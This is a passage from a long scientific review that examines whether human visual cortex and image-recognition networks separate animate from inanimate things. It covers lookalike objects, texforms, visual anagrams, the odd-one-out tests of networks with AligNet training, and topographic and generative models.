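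The researchers compared two hypotheses. The lookalikes should group with the ordinary objects if patterns follow animacy, and with the animals if patterns follow appearance. The 27 pictures make 351 pairs. Both hypotheses predict small distances for the 108 pairs from the same category and large distances for the 81 pairs of an animal and an ordinary object. They make opposite predictions for the other 162 pairs, which combine a lookalike with an animal or an ordinary object. The two matrices of predicted distances therefore correlate at only 0.07, so a match with one is almost no evidence of a match with the other.

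People who arranged the pictures by similarity used both properties but favoured animacy. The distances between pictures in their arrangements correlated at 0.66 with the animacy matrix and at 0.41 with the appearance matrix. Bracci and colleagues also tested two networks, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, which had learned to label photographs of a thousand kinds of things. In the networks' last layer, the distances between pictures correlated with the animacy matrix at 0.73 and 0.55 and with the appearance matrix at about zero, and both networks grouped the cow mug with the mug.

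In the 16 people with usable scans, by contrast, the patterns in both the front and back of VTC matched the appearance matrix better than the animacy matrix. V1 matched neither matrix, so the pictures did not differ in some trivial way that favoured one hypothesis. A search through the whole brain found no region where the animacy matrix was the better match.

The volunteers' task did not change the grouping. In some runs they reported whether each picture showed a living animal, and in others whether it looked like one. Even when they correctly answered that the cow-shaped mug was not a living animal, it evoked a pattern more like an animal's than like an ordinary object's.

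VTC does carry some information that distinguishes lookalikes from animals. In the front part, two animals evoked slightly more similar patterns than an animal and a lookalike did. In the back part, this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The front part also linked each lookalike to its animal. The cow mug's pattern was closer to the cow's than to those of other animals, but it was not reliably closer to the ordinary mug's than to those of other objects. The study used only nine sets of pictures, so its failure to find this second link is weak evidence that the link is absent. Still, the patterns gave clearer evidence that the picture had to do with a cow than that it showed a mug.

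The result is harder to interpret because the lookalikes evoked a stronger response in VTC than either animals or ordinary objects, and people took longer to answer questions about them. Bracci and colleagues attribute the stronger response to the harder decision. But a general increase doesn't easily explain why the lookalikes' response patterns resembled those of animals, since animals and ordinary objects evoked equally strong responses.

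The experiment also doesn't show which part of an animal's appearance matters. Many lookalikes have eyes and a face, and some have limbs. If these parts activate the brain areas for faces and bodies, the cow mug would fit the explanation in *Untangling the Animacy Organization* that apparent animacy is resemblance to human faces and bodies.

### Training a network to group the mug with the cow

The networks' behaviour is less surprising given their training. They learned from people's labels, and a network must ignore decoration to recognise mugs. About 40% of the categories were animals, so the networks also had to learn what distinguishes many animals from other things. The usual set of categories also includes piggy banks and teddy bears, so networks trained on it learn to separate some lookalikes from animals.

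Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, asked what training would lead a network to group pictures as humans do. They took an AlexNet trained on the standard labels and retrained its last two layers in two ways. One version learned to separate animals and lookalikes from ordinary objects, and the other learned to separate animals from both lookalikes and objects. The researchers then tested the networks on 99 new pictures, 33 each of animals, lookalikes and objects.

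They also tried training methods and network designs that might produce the human grouping indirectly. They retrained one network to separate animals from objects without showing it any lookalikes, and another to separate faces, bodies and objects. They tested a network trained on pictures with scrambled textures, which makes it rely more on shape, as people do, and another trained on categories chosen for their importance in everyday life. They also tested a recurrent network, which can send signals from later layers back to earlier ones, and CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with text.

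| Network | Correlation with lookalikes as animals | Correlation with lookalikes as objects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Retrained with lookalikes as animals | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Retrained with lookalikes as objects | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Retrained on animals and objects only | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Retrained on faces, bodies and objects | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Trained to rely on shape | 0.07 | 0.52 |
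| Trained on everyday categories | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Recurrent AlexNet | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| CLIP | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Only the network that had learned to call lookalikes animals grouped them with animals. It also best matched the front part of VTC, with a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the network that had learned the opposite and 0.08 for the standard one. CLIP placed the lookalikes about halfway between animals and objects. A captioning program built on CLIP described the cow mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it.

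The retrained network's better match with VTC is less impressive than it looks, because the network has only two output units. Two patterns of two numbers can only correlate at 1 or −1, so every distance in the network's matrix is either the smallest or the largest possible. That makes it almost a copy of the matrix the appearance hypothesis predicts, which Bracci and colleagues had already shown to match VTC. Duyck and colleagues did find similar but smaller effects in the layer before, where the patterns have many more numbers.

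Duyck and colleagues conclude that experience with animal-shaped objects is the most likely source of the human grouping. Many infants meet toy animals before real ones, and adults call a toy cow a cow. The experiment shows that such training can produce the grouping, but not that people acquire it this way. The researchers tested the alternatives one at a time, and any retraining changed only the last two layers, so a combination of alternatives or deeper changes might also work. They acknowledge that evolution could have produced the same bias, since mistaking a rock for a predator is less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a rock. Nobody knows how the brains of infants and monkeys with few or no animal toys group a cow mug, so testing them would help.

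If toys are the explanation, the exact boundary in human VTC depends partly on what people make and how they talk about it. Toys aren't needed to explain the broader contrast between animals and hammers, since the standard AlexNet separated the two without learning to treat lookalikes as animals.

These network results are now mainly of historical interest. AlexNet dates from 2012, and VGG-19 and GoogLeNet date from 2014. The results show how one generation of networks, trained in one way, treated lookalikes. Newer vision networks may treat them differently.

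### Shape and texture without a recognisable animal

An animal has a recognisable overall form, but also simpler features that animals tend to share, such as curved outlines and furry textures. In 2018, Bria Long, Chen-Ping Yu and Talia Konkle tested whether these simpler features are enough for the cortex to separate animals from objects. They used an algorithm that measures the textures in each part of a picture and builds a new picture with the same measurements. The new picture, called a texform, keeps some texture and rough form, but people can't recognise what it shows.

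Texforms of animals and objects still evoked the large-scale layout in human visual cortex, with animal texforms producing stronger responses in the regions that respond more to animals. Curvature measures predicted the response patterns well. A substantial part of the animate-inanimate division therefore doesn't require the viewer to recognise an animal. Recognition seems to matter more for using the division, since the macaques that had learned to sort pictures by animacy failed when the pictures kept only such features.

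Long, Viola Störmer and George Alvarez had found a similar effect in behaviour in 2017. People find an animal faster among objects than among other animals, and an object faster among animals than among other objects. This advantage remained when the researchers replaced all the pictures with texforms. Participants also guessed better than chance whether a texform came from an animal or an object, relying on its curvature.

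The features that survive in a texform are enough to produce some of the division, but they may not account for all of it. A picture of a real animal contains the same features, but the animal is also recognisable, which could add to the division.

### A space with two axes

If visual features are enough to organise the cortex, animacy might be only one of several dimensions along which the appearance of objects varies. Pinglei Bao, Doris Tsao and colleagues proposed in 2020 that monkey IT is organised by two dimensions. They ran pictures of many objects through AlexNet and calculated the first two principal components of the activity in a late layer. One ran roughly from animate to inanimate objects, and the other from spiky objects, with long or thin parts, to stubby ones, which are compact and rounded.

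The two axes divide objects into four groups, and the researchers found regions in IT that responded most strongly to each one. The known face patches fit the stubby, animate group, since faces are round, and the body patches fit the spiky, animate group, since bodies have limbs. Other regions responded most strongly to spiky or stubby inanimate things. On this proposal, a face patch is the part of a general map of appearance where faces fall, so the cortex does not need a special system for them.

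The animate axis in this map is a direction in a network's patterns, which the researchers named after the things at its ends. Some animals fall on the inanimate side and some objects on the animate side. *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* reports four experiments that tested people with such misplaced things. When an object's appearance matched its category, people used many visual differences to tell it from other objects, and relatedness in meaning hardly interfered. When appearance and category conflicted, people used visual information poorly or were misled by it, and relatedness in meaning made the task harder. They also miscategorized more of the conflicting objects under conditions thought to cut short the later exchange of signals between brain areas. This fits the cow mug example, where people extract the animal-like appearance automatically and need further processing to correct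 for it.

The evidence that human visual cortex has the same two axes is mixed. David Coggan and Frank Tong scanned people's brains at high resolution while showing them the pictures from the monkey experiments. Large parts of the later visual areas responded differently to spiky and stubby things, and to animate and inanimate things, but the researchers did not find the orderly sequence of maps seen in monkeys. These preferences were also hard to separate from those for faces, bodies and places.

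Faces are usually stubby and bodies usually spiky, so an area that prefers faces will seem to prefer stubby things. Elahe Yargholi and Hans Op de Beeck broke this link by using pictures of faces and bodies with varying proportions. Animacy partly explained the patterns in human visual cortex, and the patterns for faces and bodies formed clusters, but the difference between spiky and stubby things did not explain the patterns. The axis from spiky to stubby may therefore be a by-product of the areas for faces and bodies, at least in people. The animate axis had more support, but an axis of appearance and an axis of category predict much the same pattern unless the pictures include lookalikes.

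### One image in two orientations

Texforms keep many of an animal's features but make the animal unrecognisable. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, did roughly the reverse. They used an image generator to make visual anagrams, pictures that show a different thing when turned. One picture shows a dog, then a boot after a quarter turn. Both versions have the same pixels, so they have the same colours, textures and curves. The researchers kept six of several thousand pictures: dog and boot, duck and aeroplane, elephant and sofa, sheep and car, rabbit and shoes, and horse and boat.

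The first two experiments tested memory. Participants saw five of the pictures for one second. After a three-second gap, the array returned with one picture replaced, and they had to find the replacement. They were more accurate when the change crossed the animacy boundary (a boot replacing a rabbit) than when it didn't (a dog replacing the rabbit). The difference was 3.7 percentage points in the first experiment and 4.7 in the second, which left out an opening phase where participants matched the pictures to names. The dog and the boot are the same image, so the boot's textures or curves can't have made the change easier to notice.

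The next four experiments used visual search. In two, participants looked for a given picture among six and were 108 and 124 milliseconds faster when the other pictures differed from it in animacy. In the other two, they reported whether the picture was present, and the advantage was 94 and 79 milliseconds. Levin and colleagues had attributed this effect to curvature in 2001, and Long and colleagues had obtained it with texforms.

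Turning a picture changes some things, such as whether it is tall or wide. In the seventh experiment, 145 people also searched among silhouettes. Each silhouette filled the outline of a rubber band stretched around the object, so it kept the object's orientation and proportions but nobody could recognise it. The silhouettes gave an advantage of 2 milliseconds, which was not significant, compared with 76 milliseconds for the anagrams. In the eighth experiment, participants searched among written words such as "dog" and "boot". The words gave no advantage, while the anagrams gave an advantage of 114 milliseconds. The effect therefore depends on seeing the things, not just on thinking of their names.

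A reviewer objected that naturalness could explain all of this, because every animate picture in the set shows something natural and every inanimate one shows something manufactured. Boger and Firestone accept the objection but reply that naturalness would also be a high-level property, so their main claim, that vision represents more than simple features, would stand. They suggest repeating the experiments with rocks and lakes, which are natural but inanimate. Their reply is a fair defense of the main claim, but it does not support premise 2, which is specifically about animacy.

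Another reviewer pointed out that rotation changes where features fall on the retina. The researchers answer that it leaves the arrangement of an object's parts unchanged, but that is true only of the parts' positions relative to one another, not relative to the viewer. People recognise upright faces much more easily than rotated ones, and a picture that contains a dog has two eyes above a muzzle only in the orientation where it looks like a dog. An upright arrangement of facial parts may be enough to make the picture look animate, which would agree with the evidence that faces and bodies matter so much in VTC. The silhouettes cannot rule out this possibility, because they remove everything inside the outline.

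With only six pictures repeated over many trials, participants might also have learned tricks for this set. The researchers checked the early trials of the first six experiments and found the effect, or a marginal version of it, in five. They had not designed the experiments for this comparison, but the result makes it unlikely that learning explains the whole effect.

Texforms show that differences in textures and curves can be enough to separate animals from objects. Those differences are not necessary, though, since people still separate the two in anagrams, where the textures and curves are identical. The anagrams are less direct evidence about the cortex, because Boger and Firestone measured memory and search, not brain activity. Scans of people viewing anagrams would show whether the pattern in VTC changes when the dog becomes a boot.

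### A narrower premise

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what animacy means. If it means being alive, the premise is probably false, because life did not match the patterns in visual cortex once researchers separated it from the properties that usually accompany it. If it means being an animal, the cow mug counts against the premise. The best-supported version is that VTC separates things that look like animals from things that do not, with the most human-looking things at the animal end. Having a mind may also matter towards the front of VTC, but nobody has fully separated this from looking like a person.

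Looking like an animal depends on several visual cues, including curvature, texture, faces and bodies, and the anagram experiments suggest that people also use the recognised form as a whole. A defender of the original premise could reply that this is just how vision detects animacy. Life and agency are invisible in a photograph, and apart from toys, ornaments and pictures, nearly everything that looks like an animal is one. Jozwik and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that visible properties may be an intermediate step towards detecting whether something is alive. This explains why a brain would rely on appearance, but even on this view, the patterns follow appearance.

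VTC and the networks of 2014 both separated ordinary animals from ordinary objects, and a study that used only such pictures would have counted this as agreement on animacy. But they grouped the cow-shaped mug differently, so part of the agreement arose because being an animal and looking like one coincide in ordinary photographs.

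## Whether image-recognition networks make the same division

According to Premise 3, artificial networks separate animate from inanimate things before making any other division. A network could tell animals from objects without supporting this premise, because it might separate rough textures from smooth ones, or outdoor scenes from indoor ones, much more strongly.

### The 2014 comparison

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte first tested 27 older models, most of which used no labels. Some used features that engineers had designed by hand, and others, such as HMAX, imitated the stages of visual cortex. To measure how strongly a model or a brain region groups pictures by category, the researchers fitted its dissimilarity matrix with a combination of simple category matrices, for animate things, inanimate things, faces, bodies and so on. This fit explained 40% of the variation in human VTC but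 less than 16% in each model. Several models grouped the human faces together, which were all about the same size and mostly looked straight ahead. The unsupervised models did not group human faces with animal faces or reproduce the animate-inanimate division.

A version of AlexNet trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs did better. Its match with VTC rose through the layers to a τ-a of 0.24 in the next-to-last one, just below the noise ceiling's lower bound of 0.26. (These are the paper's own figures. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam give slightly lower ones for it.) Even so, every layer grouped pictures by category less strongly than VTC. The next-to-last layer separated animate from inanimate things less strongly than VTC did, though it separated human from animal faces, and natural from artificial things, more strongly.

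The researchers then tried to improve the match. Using 884 other pictures, they trained three classifiers on that layer, to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from everything else and bodies from everything else. They added the classifiers' outputs to the network's eight layers and weighted the eleven parts to fit the human brain data, testing the weights on pictures they had not used to choose them. The match rose to 0.38, within the noise ceiling, which suggests that AlexNet contained the information needed to imitate VTC, but in the wrong proportions. The same procedure did not help the older models. Their match fell to 0.13, from 0.17 for a plain combination of all 27.

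This supports premise 3 less than it may seem. The researchers trained one classifier to separate animate from inanimate pictures, so the final match shows that the division can be built from AlexNet's features, but not that AlexNet makes it by itself. The comparison also can't show that labels were crucial, because AlexNet differed from the older models in design and had seen far more pictures. Those older models that needed training used only the 884 pictures, and AlexNet had seen more than a thousand times as many.

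### Training without labels

Self-supervised networks allow a fairer test of the effect of labels, because researchers can keep the network's design and the photographs the same. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, did this with AlexNet. They made five variants of each photograph by changing the crop and the colours. Training moved the network's patterns for the five variants towards their average, and away from the patterns for the 4,096 most recent images.

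Photographs of the same kind of thing ended up near each other. To measure this, the researchers gave each photograph the label most common among its nearest neighbours, out of 1,000 possible labels. That label was correct 37% of the time, compared with 59% for a network trained on labels and 3.5% for an untrained one.

Konkle and Alvarez then compared the networks with brain scans of people viewing two sets of pictures. One set showed eight things, some animate and some inanimate, each in five orientations. The other showed 72 everyday objects. They used a linear model to predict each voxel's response from the networks, then used the predicted responses to predict the brain's dissimilarity matrix. The self-supervised networks predicted this matrix as well as the label-trained ones, which were never significantly better after correction for multiple tests.

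When the researchers compared the matrices directly, without fitting any weights, the result changed in one case. The label-trained network better matched the front part of the ventral visual cortex for the set that included animate things. This comparison is the closest to premise 3 and suggests that the self-supervised networks held some of the relevant information in a less prominent form. That information may have little to do with animacy. Konkle and Alvarez think it concerns orientation, because the set was designed to test whether a thing keeps its pattern when it is turned. The set also contained only eight things, which is too few to settle which division comes first.

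In their experiments with other training photographs, networks that had seen only scenes, or a mixture of objects, faces and places, matched the brain about as well as those trained on ImageNet. A network trained only on faces did much worse on the set with animate things, but matched the front region about as well as the others on the 72 objects. In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues compared more than 200 networks with human brain scans. They found that a network's design and training goal made little difference to how well it predicted responses in later visual areas, and that its training images made more.

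Researchers have also looked for single units that prefer one category, as many neurons in visual cortex do. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, showed a self-supervised AlexNet the pictures that researchers use to find the areas for faces, bodies, scenes and words in a person's brain. In one late layer, 36% of the units preferred one of these four categories. In an untrained network, 15% did, and their preferences did not carry over to a second set of pictures.

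The researchers also switched off each group of units in turn to see which of the 1,000 ImageNet categories became harder to recognise, and found that different groups affected different categories. The losses in recognition from any two groups were almost uncorrelated on average (0.02), and those from the face and scene units were negatively correlated (−0.21). *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* reports face and scene units in eight more self-supervised networks.

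So a network can develop, without labels, some of the specialised responses found in visual cortex. But face units and body units are not enough for an animate-inanimate division. The network has a larger animate category only if faces and bodies evoke patterns more like each other than like those evoked by scenes or tools.

### Odd-one-out choices at three levels

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) present the strongest evidence against premise 3 in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They argue that networks represent similarities among closely related things, such as breeds of dog, well but do much worse with broad relations, such as the one between a dog and a fish.

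To test this, they collected a dataset called Levels, in which 473 people chose the odd one out of three ImageNet photographs. The triplets came in three kinds:

- *Coarse* triplets showed things from three different categories.
- *Fine* triplets showed three things from one category.
- *Boundary* triplets showed two things from one category and one from another.

ImageNet has many dog breeds and bird species, so the researchers first merged its 1,000 categories into 717 broader ones and drew equally from each. Five people judged each triplet.

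For a network, the researchers calculated the similarity of each pair of pictures by multiplying the two patterns unit by unit and adding up the products. They took the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out. They then counted how often this matched the choice of most people, which guessing would do 33% of the time.

An earlier, longer version of the paper (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for seven vision transformers, which are networks that cut a picture into patches and pass information between them. The seven differ mainly in training, and the three trained with labels also differ in size.

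| Network | Training signal | Boundary triplets | Coarse triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | labels | 92% | 40% |
| ViT-B (medium) | labels | 89% | 36% |
| ViT-L (large) | labels | 94% | 35% |
| CapPa | writing captions | 70% | 43% |
| SigLIP | matching pictures with text | 82% | 47% |
| DINOv1 | self-supervised | 90% | 52% |
| DINOv2 | self-supervised | 90% | 57% |
| One person against the majority of the others | | 89% | 62% |

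The largest label-trained network was nearly perfect on boundary triplets and almost at chance on coarse ones. Its training probably explains both results. To label photographs correctly, a network has to keep its 1,000 categories apart, but placing a lizard closer to a dog than to a fern doesn't make its labels more accurate. If it places all the categories about equally far apart, boundary triplets are easy and the choice in a coarse triplet is close to random.

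The medium-sized label-trained network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives another example. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out from a fox, a cat and a starfish, but most vision models pick the cat. The background and texture of the photographs seem to affect the models' groupings more than what the photographs show.

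Levels is also only an indirect test of animacy. The fox, cat and starfish in that example are all animals, so a network could get the triplet wrong and still separate animals from everything else. The published scores do not distinguish all-animal triplets from those that mix animate and inanimate things.

Still, the lowest scores are hard to reconcile with premise 3, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a third of the categories were animate. Two-thirds of the coarse triplets would then contain both animate and inanimate things. If animacy were a network's dominant division, its odd one out in these mixed triplets would nearly always be the only animate or only inanimate thing. Suppose most people made that choice in 70% of the mixed triplets, and the network was at chance on the rest of the coarse triplets. The network would agree with people in ⅔ × 70% + ⅓ × 33% = 58% of cases. Even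 if people followed animacy in only half of the mixed triplets, they would agree in 44%. All three label-trained networks scored below that. DINOv2's 57% is compatible with a dominant division by animacy, but other similarities could produce the same score.

The low scores do not seem to result from this way of calculating similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues also used correlations between patterns to compare the networks with earlier judgements, which people had made by arranging pictures of objects on a screen. The label-trained networks' matrices correlated with the human matrix at only 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.49 for DINOv2.

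### Other training images and language

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four older network designs trained on ImageNet and on Ecoset, a collection of the same size whose 565 categories were chosen to resemble what people encounter and talk about. They conclude that the Ecoset versions agree less with people in most settings. ImageNet's odd selection of categories may therefore not be the reason networks differ from people.

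On coarse triplets, however, the Ecoset version scored higher for three of the four designs. AlexNet reached 43% with Ecoset and 38% with ImageNet, and Inception reached 46% with Ecoset and 36% with ImageNet. Ecoset's disadvantage was mostly on boundary triplets, where the comparison is unfair because Levels uses ImageNet's photographs and categories. More natural categories may therefore help a little with broad similarities, but they do not close the gap with people, since none of the four designs reached 47%.

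Language seems to help more. The researchers gave the same triplets to two of Google's Gemini models, which process both pictures and text, and asked which image was least similar to the others. On coarse triplets, Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with most people 55% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% of the time, close to the 62% for one person against the others. The test measured the models' answers rather than distances between their internal patterns, so the models could have named the three things and reasoned about them. The result shows that a system trained on pictures and text can use broad categories as people do, but not whether the visual patterns inside Gemini divide by animacy first.

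### Training networks on human-like judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to give networks the missing structure. The THINGS database had millions of human odd-one-out choices, but they covered only 1,854 pictures. Large networks trained directly on this set soon overfit it and get worse at other tasks. The researchers' solution, AligNet, has three steps.

The first step produces a teacher, a network whose similarities resemble human ones. The researchers took a large version of SigLIP, left its weights alone and added an adjustable layer, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, which can stretch, rotate and shift the patterns. They trained this layer on the THINGS choices, with a penalty that discouraged it from disturbing the network's existing structure. If *S*(*a*, *b*) is the similarity of pictures *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that people will pair these two and reject *c* is

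*P*(*a*, *b*) = *e*^*S*(*a*, *b*) / (*e*^*S*(*a*, *b*) + *e*^*S*(*a*, *c*) + *e*^*S*(*b*, *c*)).

For example, similarities of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. Training brought the teacher's probabilities close to estimates of how people's choices vary, so the teacher also reflects how uncertain people are. Its agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44% to 62%, against a ceiling of 67%.

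In the second step, the researchers used the teacher to generate judgements for pictures that nobody had compared. They sorted ImageNet's photographs into clusters by the teacher's patterns, without using the labels. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet.

The third step trains other networks, called students, to produce the same probabilities. Training changes all of a student's weights, though a penalty keeps them near their starting values.

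After this training, each of the seven networks matched the majority's answer on 66% to 69% of the coarse triplets. The figure for people is lower, at 62%, because it measures how often a person agrees with other people, and each person's quirks reduce that agreement. A network that predicts the typical answer doesn't have this disadvantage.

Some of the improvement came without human similarity judgements. When the researchers skipped the first step and used the unadjusted SigLIP as the teacher, the medium-sized label-trained network's score on coarse triplets still rose from 36% to 56%. Human influence remained, because SigLIP had learned from text that people wrote. With the unadjusted teacher, DINOv2's score fell from 57% to 49%.

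In a separate analysis, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that AligNet training also moved the networks' representations of living things closer together, did the same more weakly for nonliving things, and moved the two groups apart. These changes were significant in every network they analysed. The division was therefore weaker before training than after. But they reported only the change, so their analysis doesn't show how strong the division was beforehand or whether another division was stronger.

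The researchers plotted 85,000 ImageNet photographs along the first two principal components of each network's patterns, which gives some evidence on that point. In the label-trained network that Lampinen and Greff show, animals, food and furniture were mixed together, and a buffalo, a spider and some grass lay close to one another. If "first" means the largest component, animacy was not this network's first division on ordinary photographs. After training on human-like judgements, animals and food were clearly separate from furniture, clothing and musical instruments, but food formed a group of its own, as it does in parts of human visual cortex.

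AligNet training helped networks with a task other than imitating people. When the researchers gave each network a single labelled example of every category in a new collection, the training improved the results in 32 of 40 cases. Most of the improvement remained when the teacher had learned nothing from the odd-one-out choices, so the human judgements contributed only a little. The collections also use categories that people devised, which gives an advantage to a network that arranges things as people do. Both points weaken the argument a defender of natural abstractions could make from this result, that the human arrangement captures something about the world.

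### Information that is readable but not dominant

In 2014, a classifier using the next-to-last layer of AlexNet separated animate from inanimate pictures with 96% accuracy, yet the AlexNet in the Levels tests agreed with people on only 38% of coarse triplets. These results appear to conflict, but both can be true of the same network, because a classifier can pick out a difference that hardly affects the overall similarities between pictures.

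Suppose a network has three units. The first outputs 5 when the background is a lawn and −5 when it is a room. The second outputs 3 for a furry texture and −3 for a smooth one. The third outputs 1 for animate things and −1 for inanimate ones. A dog on a lawn produces (5, 3, 1), a cat in a room (−5, 3, 1) and a hammer on a lawn (5, −3, −1).

A classifier that uses only the third unit always classifies animacy correctly. But the similarity of the dog and the hammer is 25 − 9 − 1 = 15, while that of the dog and the cat is −25 + 9 + 1 = −15, so the cat is the odd one out. If the three units vary independently across a large set of pictures, and each unit's two values are equally common, animacy accounts for 1/(25 + 9 + 1), or about 3%, of the variance.

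Multiplying the third unit by 10 changes the similarity of the dog and the cat to 84 and that of the dog and the hammer to −84, so the hammer becomes the odd one out. Animacy then accounts for 75% of the variance. The division could already be read out, and the scaling made it dominant without the network learning anything new.

The adjustable layer in the first step of AligNet does this kind of stretching. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried the layer alone on the student networks, without changing the networks' weights. The scores on coarse triplets show which networks already had the information for human-like choices in an accessible form.

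| Network | Unaltered | With an adjustable layer | After full AligNet training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| ViT-B (labels) | 36% | 41% | 68% |
| ViT-L (labels) | 35% | 42% | 69% |
| CapPa (captions) | 43% | 67% | 66% |
| SigLIP (pictures and text) | 47% | 68% | 68% |
| DINOv1 (self-supervised) | 52% | 58% | 66% |
| DINOv2 (self-supervised) | 57% | 66% | 69% |

For CapPa, SigLIP and DINOv2, adding the extra layer worked almost as well as retraining the whole network, or slightly better. Their patterns already contained the broad similarities, but in the wrong proportions. The label-trained networks improved by only five to seven percentage points, so either they contained much less of this information or they held it in a form that stretching and rotating could not recover. In 2014, by contrast, reweighting worked only for the network trained on labels. The conclusion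 that a network needs labels to resemble visual cortex therefore does not extend to broad similarities in newer networks.

These scores cover all the broad similarities that people notice, and animacy is only one of them. A network trained on labels might still separate animals from objects well with the right classifier, as AlexNet did, but fail to group vehicles or musical instruments as people do.

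The picture sets also differ in ways that affect how prominent animacy is. The 2014 photographs showed isolated objects, half of them animate. ImageNet's photographs have backgrounds, and a lizard photographed among leaves looks more like a picture of a plant than it would on a blank background. A network can therefore divide one set largely by animacy and another largely by scenery or texture.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, asked more generally what determines a network's similarities. They generated odd-one-out choices from VGG-16 and derived dimensions from them, as researchers do with human choices. The network's dimensions reflected both meaning and appearance, but appearance dominated, whereas meaning dominated in people. This fits the dog and hammer example, in which the network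 represents the meaningful distinction but other features outweigh it.

Chen and Bonner (2025) found in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* that networks of very different designs share a set of dimensions. Yet before AligNet training, the large-scale arrangement on a map differed greatly from one network to the next. This may be because a shared dimension can account for much more of the variation in one network's representations than in another's.

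Whether premise 3 is true therefore depends on what "first" means. Several kinds of network carry enough information to tell animate from inanimate pictures, but they might also carry enough to tell cars from boats, or red things from blue ones. Animacy comes first only if it outweighs the other differences without help from a classifier or an adjustable layer. The label-trained networks fail that test on ordinary photographs. The best self-supervised network might pass it, but nobody has yet compared its animate-inanimate division with its other divisions on a broad set of pictures.

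### Networks with a map

In human VTC, the animate-inanimate division is also a matter of place, with animals towards the outer side and objects towards the midline. An ordinary network has nothing comparable, because it makes no difference which unit is next to which. A topographic network gives each unit a fixed position on a simulated sheet of cortex. Its training reduces a combined error,

total error = task error + α × spatial error,

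where the spatial error is large when neighbouring units respond differently and α sets how much this matters. The idea comes from the brain, where placing cells with similar jobs close together keeps the connections between them short.

In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work in which image-recognition networks developed clusters for faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Topographic networks and related models also developed large-scale gradients of animacy and real-world size. No one specified where these clusters or gradients should appear, so a map of this kind can arise from image features and a pressure for neighbouring units to respond similarly.

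To test how far the resemblance goes, Cortinovis and colleagues scanned 18 people while they looked at three kinds of body part (faces, bodies and hands) and three kinds of object. The objects were tools such as scissors, other graspable things such as bottles, and large things such as vehicles. In VTC, the areas for body parts did not overlap with those for objects.

On the side of the left hemisphere, by contrast, the area for hands overlapped with the area for tools, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 1 means that the smaller area lies entirely inside the larger. Of the three kinds of object, tools evoked the strongest response there and large things the weakest, the reverse of the order in VTC. The researchers conclude that the lateral area is organised partly by action, since people act with both hands and tools. So even in the human brain, some visual areas group animate things with inanimate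 ones.

The researchers showed the same pictures to five copies of a self-supervised topographic network, each trained from different random weights. They measured how often units that responded to one category also responded to another, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship. The score was 0.68 among body parts, 0.74 among objects and 0.51 between the two groups. Body parts and objects had separate clusters, but a score of 0.51 means that responding to one group made a unit neither more nor less likely to respond to the other. The network's division may be less sharp than the one in VTC, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

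The networks showed no sign of the action layout. Units for hands coincided as much with units for other graspable things as with units for tools (0.59 in both cases). Cortinovis and colleagues also tested two ordinary networks, one trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise actions in video clips. In most layers of all three kinds of network, dissimilarities followed animacy more closely than shape or action, and they never significantly followed action.

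This result supports premise 3 less strongly than it appears to, because "animacy" here means the difference between human body parts and objects. The pictures included no animals, and half of them showed body parts, which gives that difference a large influence on the matrix. Animacy also had a strong effect in the early layers, which respond to simple features, so differences in colour, texture or outline probably contributed. A network that separates body parts from objects in this set could still group a lizard with plants.

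The missing action layout is harder to attribute to the choice of pictures, because the same pictures revealed it in people. Cortinovis and colleagues suggest that the brain could learn to link hands and tools by often seeing them together, or through the experience of moving a hand to do something. The network trained on video clips showed no such link, even though the clips presumably included many hands holding things, which slightly favours the second explanation.

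## The division in generative models and language models

An image generator has to produce a plausible background, lighting and fur as well as an animal, whereas a recognition network can discard whatever does not help it tell pictures apart. Animacy therefore competes with more differences in a generator than in a recognition network. In a language model, it also competes with grammar.

### Where an image generator could represent a category

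A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into a picture, and a discriminator, which classifies pictures as real or generated. Training improves both until the discriminator can no longer tell the generator's pictures from photographs. Similar latent vectors then produce similar pictures, so moving the vector in one direction might change the pictures from animals to objects.

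A single number in the latent vector often controls several features at once. Dado, Papale and colleagues explain in *Brain2GAN* (2024) that a generator trained on mostly long-haired women and short-haired men may tie hair length to gender. StyleGAN, a widely used GAN, reduces this problem by using a small extra network to convert the latent vector *z* into a second vector, *w*, that separates such features better.

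Some generators also receive a category. BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, takes 128 random numbers and another 128, called the class embedding, that represent one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. If the embeddings for dogs and cats were close together and far from the one for hammers, BigGAN would have learned that arrangement on its own, although people had labeled the pictures it was trained on.

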